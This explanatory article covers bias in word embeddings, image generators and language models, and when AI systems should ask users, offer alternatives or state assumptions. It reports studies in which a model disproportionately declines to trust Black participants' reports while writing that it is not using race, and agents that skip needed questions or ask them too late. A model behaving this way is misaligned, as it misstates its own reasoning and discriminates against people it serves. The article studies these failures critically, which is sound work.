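The result has no component along g, so by that measure the bias is zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remained. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had also been closer to "she" before the correction.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had originally been most biased and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. With a second method, which tried to confine gender to a single number during training and then discard it, they matched 85.6% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. Another program, trained on some of the words, predicted the original gender of the others with 89% accuracy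 for the first method and 97% for the second.

Some of this similarity is legitimate. Nurses and caregivers do related work, and an embedding that separated them would be less useful. But the similarities can still let a system discriminate. In Gonen and Goldberg's example, a program that screens job applications could learn to use other words in a CV to favour men, even without direct information about gender.

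Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues found a comparable problem in image generators in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025). They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, and two corrected versions of it. A language model wrote natural-sounding prompts that didn't mention gender, and a search procedure steered it towards prompts that produced as many men as possible. In one example, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

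| Prompts | Men, original model | Men, after fine-tuning | Men, corrected during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard job prompts written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Neutral prompts by a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Prompts from the search for male bias | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The search looks for bad cases, so its figures don't describe typical use. Fine-tuning also reduced the share of men in every row, so it did more than hide the bias. But a developer who checked only the standard job prompts would have seen 49% men and might have thought the problem was solved. The correction during generation is even harder to judge from one set of prompts, because it produced too few men on the standard prompts and too many on the ones Plitsis and colleagues found by searching.

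## Asking, offering alternatives or declining to assume

A corrected default is still a guess. To avoid guessing silently, a system can ask the user, show more than one version, or leave the detail out.

Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the trouble it would cause, exceeds the trouble of answering a question. Suppose a wrong guess causes the user 10 units of trouble and answering a question causes 2. If the system is 70% confident in its guess, guessing causes 3 units on average (0.3 × 10), so it should ask. At 90% confidence, guessing causes only 1 unit on average, so it should respond without asking. The two options are equal at 80% confidence.

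This rule assumes that the user's reply resolves the ambiguity. *Value of Information* (2026) uses a more general version, which compares the expected result after a reply with the expected result of acting now, then subtracts a penalty for asking. A vague question that cuts the chance of an error from 30% to 10% reduces the expected loss by 2 units, which barely outweighs the penalty. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people behave similarly and ask when their best available action risks a large loss.

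Asking is less useful when users can easily correct a wrong guess. If correcting a wrong flag beside the Eiffel Tower takes one unit of effort, guessing at 70% confidence takes an expected 0.3 units. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that weighs asking against guessing by simulating how the user might reply. In a test on ambiguous questions with a small model, it asked less when simulated users could correct its answers, while the other methods asked more. In a separate test on cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

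### Who bears the cost of not asking

A rule for when to ask users what they want can be right for the average user and still make the system ask too rarely for a minority. Suppose 90% of users want A, 10% want B, and the system can't tell them apart. It assigns A a 90% probability for every user, which is high enough that it never asks. The table gives the total loss for 100 users.

| Rule | 90 A users | 10 B users | All users |
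|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A without asking | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ask everyone | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Answering without asking leads to a smaller total loss, as in the model by Park, Donahue and Raghavan when the minority is small, but the B users bear all of it. Each loses 10 units instead of the 2 they would have lost by being asked a question.

The rule can also fail by its own standard if its inputs are wrong. If each B user loses 25 units from an error, guessing loses 250 units in total, and asking everyone is the better choice. A developer who estimated the loss from typical users' mistakes would miss this. Overestimating the size of the majority has a similar effect. If only 75% of users want A, guessing loses an average of 2.5 units per user, and the system should have asked.

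Asking is more worthwhile when the system remembers the answer. Suppose a wrong guess carries a penalty of 10 and a question carries a penalty of 2. If the same detail comes up in ten requests, guessing each time with 90% confidence leads to a total penalty of 10 on average, compared with 2 for asking once. This works for lasting facts, such as which passport a user holds or whether they have a food allergy, but the product then has to store personal information.

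### Choosing what to ask about

A request for a picture leaves too many details open for a system to ask about them all. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents an image agent that lists the likely contents of a picture in a "belief graph". For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 9% chance that the food is American and a 35% chance that there is a fork. Each item also has an importance score from 0 to 1.

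One version of the agent multiplies each item's importance by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and asks about the item with the highest score. In an invented example, cuisine has an importance of 0.9 and four equally likely options, which give 2 bits of entropy, so it scores 1.8. The kind of wood has an importance of 0.3 and eight equally likely options, which give 3 bits, so it scores 0.9. The agent therefore asks about cuisine.

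The researchers tested three versions of the agent with simulated users who had a particular picture in mind, and all three beat a generator that asked nothing on nearly every automatic measure. Human raters chose a picture by one of the agents as the best match in roughly 80% of cases or more, but random choice would have favored the agents 75% of the time, because each comparison had three of their pictures and only one from the ordinary generator.

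The version with the best automatic scores overall chose its questions based on the conversation so far, not the graph, and followed general principles such as asking about what is uncertain and not repeating a question. The version with the formula sometimes asked about things the user had already mentioned, such as whether the picture should include a cake.

Hahn and colleagues also assume that everybody agrees on what is important. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, point out that someone making a furniture advertisement may care more about the breakfast table than about the food.

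Their own system learns which questions are useful. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some details, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover as many as possible by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, the share it recovered rose from 28% before training to 78% after. Without any questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the training improved its questions rather than its guesses.

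The improvement also held for 76 people who had to describe a picture in front of them. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one. They also finished sooner and got closer matches with the trained model, although its questions were about 21 words longer. However, the participants knew exactly what they wanted, and a person who hasn't yet decided may find the same questions harder to answer.

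### Do current models ask?

Models often recognise that a question is ambiguous without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time when given the question alone.

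Those figures probably overstate the gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it. Most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their success came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous".

Agents that carry out long tasks ask more often, but the rate varies greatly. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on office tasks with missing information and let them question the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The software around the model also affects how often agents ask. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents asked for clarification at rates of 8.5% to 10.7% with most such software and 26.6% with one program, NullClaw.

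An agent can ask a question too late for the answer to help. When Gulati and colleagues supplied a missing goal after 10% of the work, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of one set of tasks, compared with 40% when they never learned it. After 70% of the work, learning the goal made no difference. Learning about missing data sources still helped up to about halfway through. In the sessions where the models could ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude asked at 50%, which is too late for a missing goal.

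More reasoning doesn't reliably make models better at asking for clarification. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that reasoning models' questions on programming tasks were not much better than other models'. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that several models asked for less clarification when they reasoned for longer. Training models specifically for this looks more promising. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear ones.

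### When the questions become the default

A system can ask everybody the same unhelpful questions. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to learn how people like their answers, such as with formal definitions or humour. The model could ask five questions, and its only reward was a score for the final answer.

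On one medical problem, the researchers compared the model's conversations with eight simulated users who had entirely different preferences. The model asked all eight the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, which none of them cared about. Each user said they had no strong preference in reply to four of the five questions, and the model carried on regardless.

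This example covers only one problem and eight users, but the wider results are similar. When two users gave different replies, the model never changed its next question on mathematics problems, and it changed it 21% to 28% of the time on the other three sets of problems. Bose and colleagues explain that a single reward at the end doesn't show which questions were useful, so the model learns a sequence of questions that does adequately on average, which is the "always A" rule applied to questions. On three of the four sets, the trained questioner did worse than a system that asked nothing and wrote for the average user.

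The researchers' alternative learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, it asks next about formal definitions. It changed its next question in 39% to 62% of the comparisons and matched users' preferences better on all four sets. But choosing questions this way saved only about one question compared with choosing them at random. Most of the gain came from inferring preferences it had never asked about, and those inferences are defaults too. A user who likes both formal definitions and jokes may get an answer without jokes. All the users were simulated, so it isn't clear how often real people's preferences would differ from the learned patterns.

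### Two translations instead of one

A translation system can sometimes show the alternatives without asking the user a question. In 2018, Google Translate began offering feminine and masculine versions of some translations. The feature covered single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and sentences from Turkish into English. For instance, the Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* produced both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

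Google's first method for sentences missed up to 40% of the Turkish sentences that should have had both a masculine and a feminine translation. In 2020, the company introduced a method that starts by translating the sentence normally. If the translation adds a gender that the source sentence left open, a second model rewrites it in the other gender, and the system shows both versions if they differ only in gender. Google used this for translations from Finnish, Hungarian, Persian and Turkish into English, and from English into Spanish. Microsoft added a similar feature to Bing in 2023 for English into French, Italian and Spanish. Both services may cover more languages now.

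Two translations, one masculine and one feminine, are enough when a sentence mentions one person of unstated gender. "The doctor phoned the lawyer and the teacher" could need eight translations in Spanish, because each of the three people could be a man or a woman. Letting the reader change the gender of each word separately would avoid a long list. Masculine and feminine forms may not suit a nonbinary person, and a program that passes translations on without showing them to anyone still has to pick one.

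### Stating the assumption

An interface can also make one guess and show it to the user. Users of the image agent by Hahn and colleagues can open the belief graph and change an entry, such as the cuisine, without rewriting the prompt. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) describes a system that lists each ambiguous part of a request with the user's clarification or the model's own answer. A "creativity level" controls how much the system fills in by itself.

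In a survey by Hahn and colleagues, 88% of 143 regular users of image generators thought a graph of a picture's contents could help them. They were judging a proposed feature, so the figure doesn't show how many people would open the graph and correct it.

A stated assumption can still be wrong. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details, such as the period or a technical term, from complete research questions. They gave the shortened questions to three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, and scored the reports against the original questions. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they generally stated an assumption and continued.

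In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed the gap. The researchers suggest that agents mainly notice the gaps that are hardest to fill, which would explain the result even if stating an assumption does no harm. The test also scored only the first report, before anyone could correct the assumption.

Stating an assumption is most useful when correcting it would waste little work. Changing the cuisine in a picture takes seconds, but repeating a long research task is slow and expensive, so a research agent has more reason to ask before it starts. Readers may also miss a wrong assumption in the agents' reports, because the citations were no less accurate when the question was vague. A reader could check every source and find it sound even though the report answered the wrong question.

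### When leaving it blank has a cost

Declining to assume is sometimes the safest choice, as when Panda and colleagues told models not to guess who was asking about a cruise. But what a model leaves out can also follow a pattern, as the gender-neutral animal stories showed.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) measures a pattern of this kind with a guessing game. A model has to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from. It sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. The model must estimate the probability that the report is true, without knowing that the correct probability is 80%. An estimate of exactly 50% makes the report uninformative, and the researchers count it as declining to assess the participant.

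Only the description of the participant changed, with versions such as "a Black male professor" or "another participant, who is left-handed". The 6,600 sessions covered six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The racial gap was widest in GPT-5.6 Luna with high reasoning effort.

| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | Black participant | White participant |
|---|---|---|
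| Sessions where the model declined | 46% | 9% |
| Average estimate when it didn't decline | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Average estimate over all sessions | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The bottom row combines the other two. For Black participants, it is 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5, or 0.69. An auditor who left out the declined sessions, as many do, would conclude that the model slightly favoured Black participants.

Arnold and colleagues had set out five hypotheses, and the one about race held clearly in only two of the six models.

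| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Any description makes models decline more, even an irrelevant one | Supported overall, but Claude Opus 5 never declined |
| Models decline more often for Black than for white participants | Clear in GPT-5.6 Luna and, as outright refusals to respond, in Claude Fable 5.1 (66% against 41%) |
| When models do give an estimate, they trust Black participants at least as much | Held almost everywhere |
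| More reasoning widens the racial gap in declining | Clear only in Luna, where it grew from 21 to 39 percentage points |
| Scoring estimates against the truth removes the gap | Largely held: after twelve rounds, trust differed by less than 0.02 in at least four of five set-ups |

GPT-5.6 Terra even declined somewhat more often for white participants, so the results don't show that language models in general discount what Black people report. But a model can do so while describing itself as impartial. When Luna declined, it often wrote that it wasn't using the person's race.

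Simple instructions made matters worse. Warning Luna, at low effort, that reports are not always accurate raised the rate at which it declined from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant made it decline in 63% to 93% of sessions for every group, including participants with no description. Showing the model after each round whether the report had been true worked, but many real decisions provide such feedback too late or not at all.

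### Erasure or a wrong guess

Arnold and colleagues argue that avoidance can erase the people it should protect. They call this "invisibilization", a term from Latin America for leaving Black and Indigenous people out of the categories a society uses to count its members. For example, a system that sorts complaints could set aside Black residents' reports more often than white residents' reports without making a hostile judgement about either group.

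The usual reply is that wrongly inferring an identity is worse than leaving it blank, which avoids the risks of guessing. A wrong guess can attach a stereotype to someone who never mentioned the subject, and a correct one can expose something private, such as a person's religion.

These arguments apply to different cases. Nobody told the model the race of the person asking about a cruise, so declining to guess it loses nothing, and the reply is right. In the urn game, the model knew the participant's race and discarded the report along with it, when it could have ignored the race and kept the report. An invented bear has no true gender to get wrong, so the reply does not apply, and neutral stories can cause only one of the two harms, erasure.

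Both concerns apply when the text is about a real person. The Finnish pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she", so a translator translating a news story about a surgeon may not know which to use in English. "He" could be wrong, and "they" could hide that the surgeon was the first woman to hold her post. The translator can avoid both problems by showing two versions or asking the user, who may know who the surgeon is.
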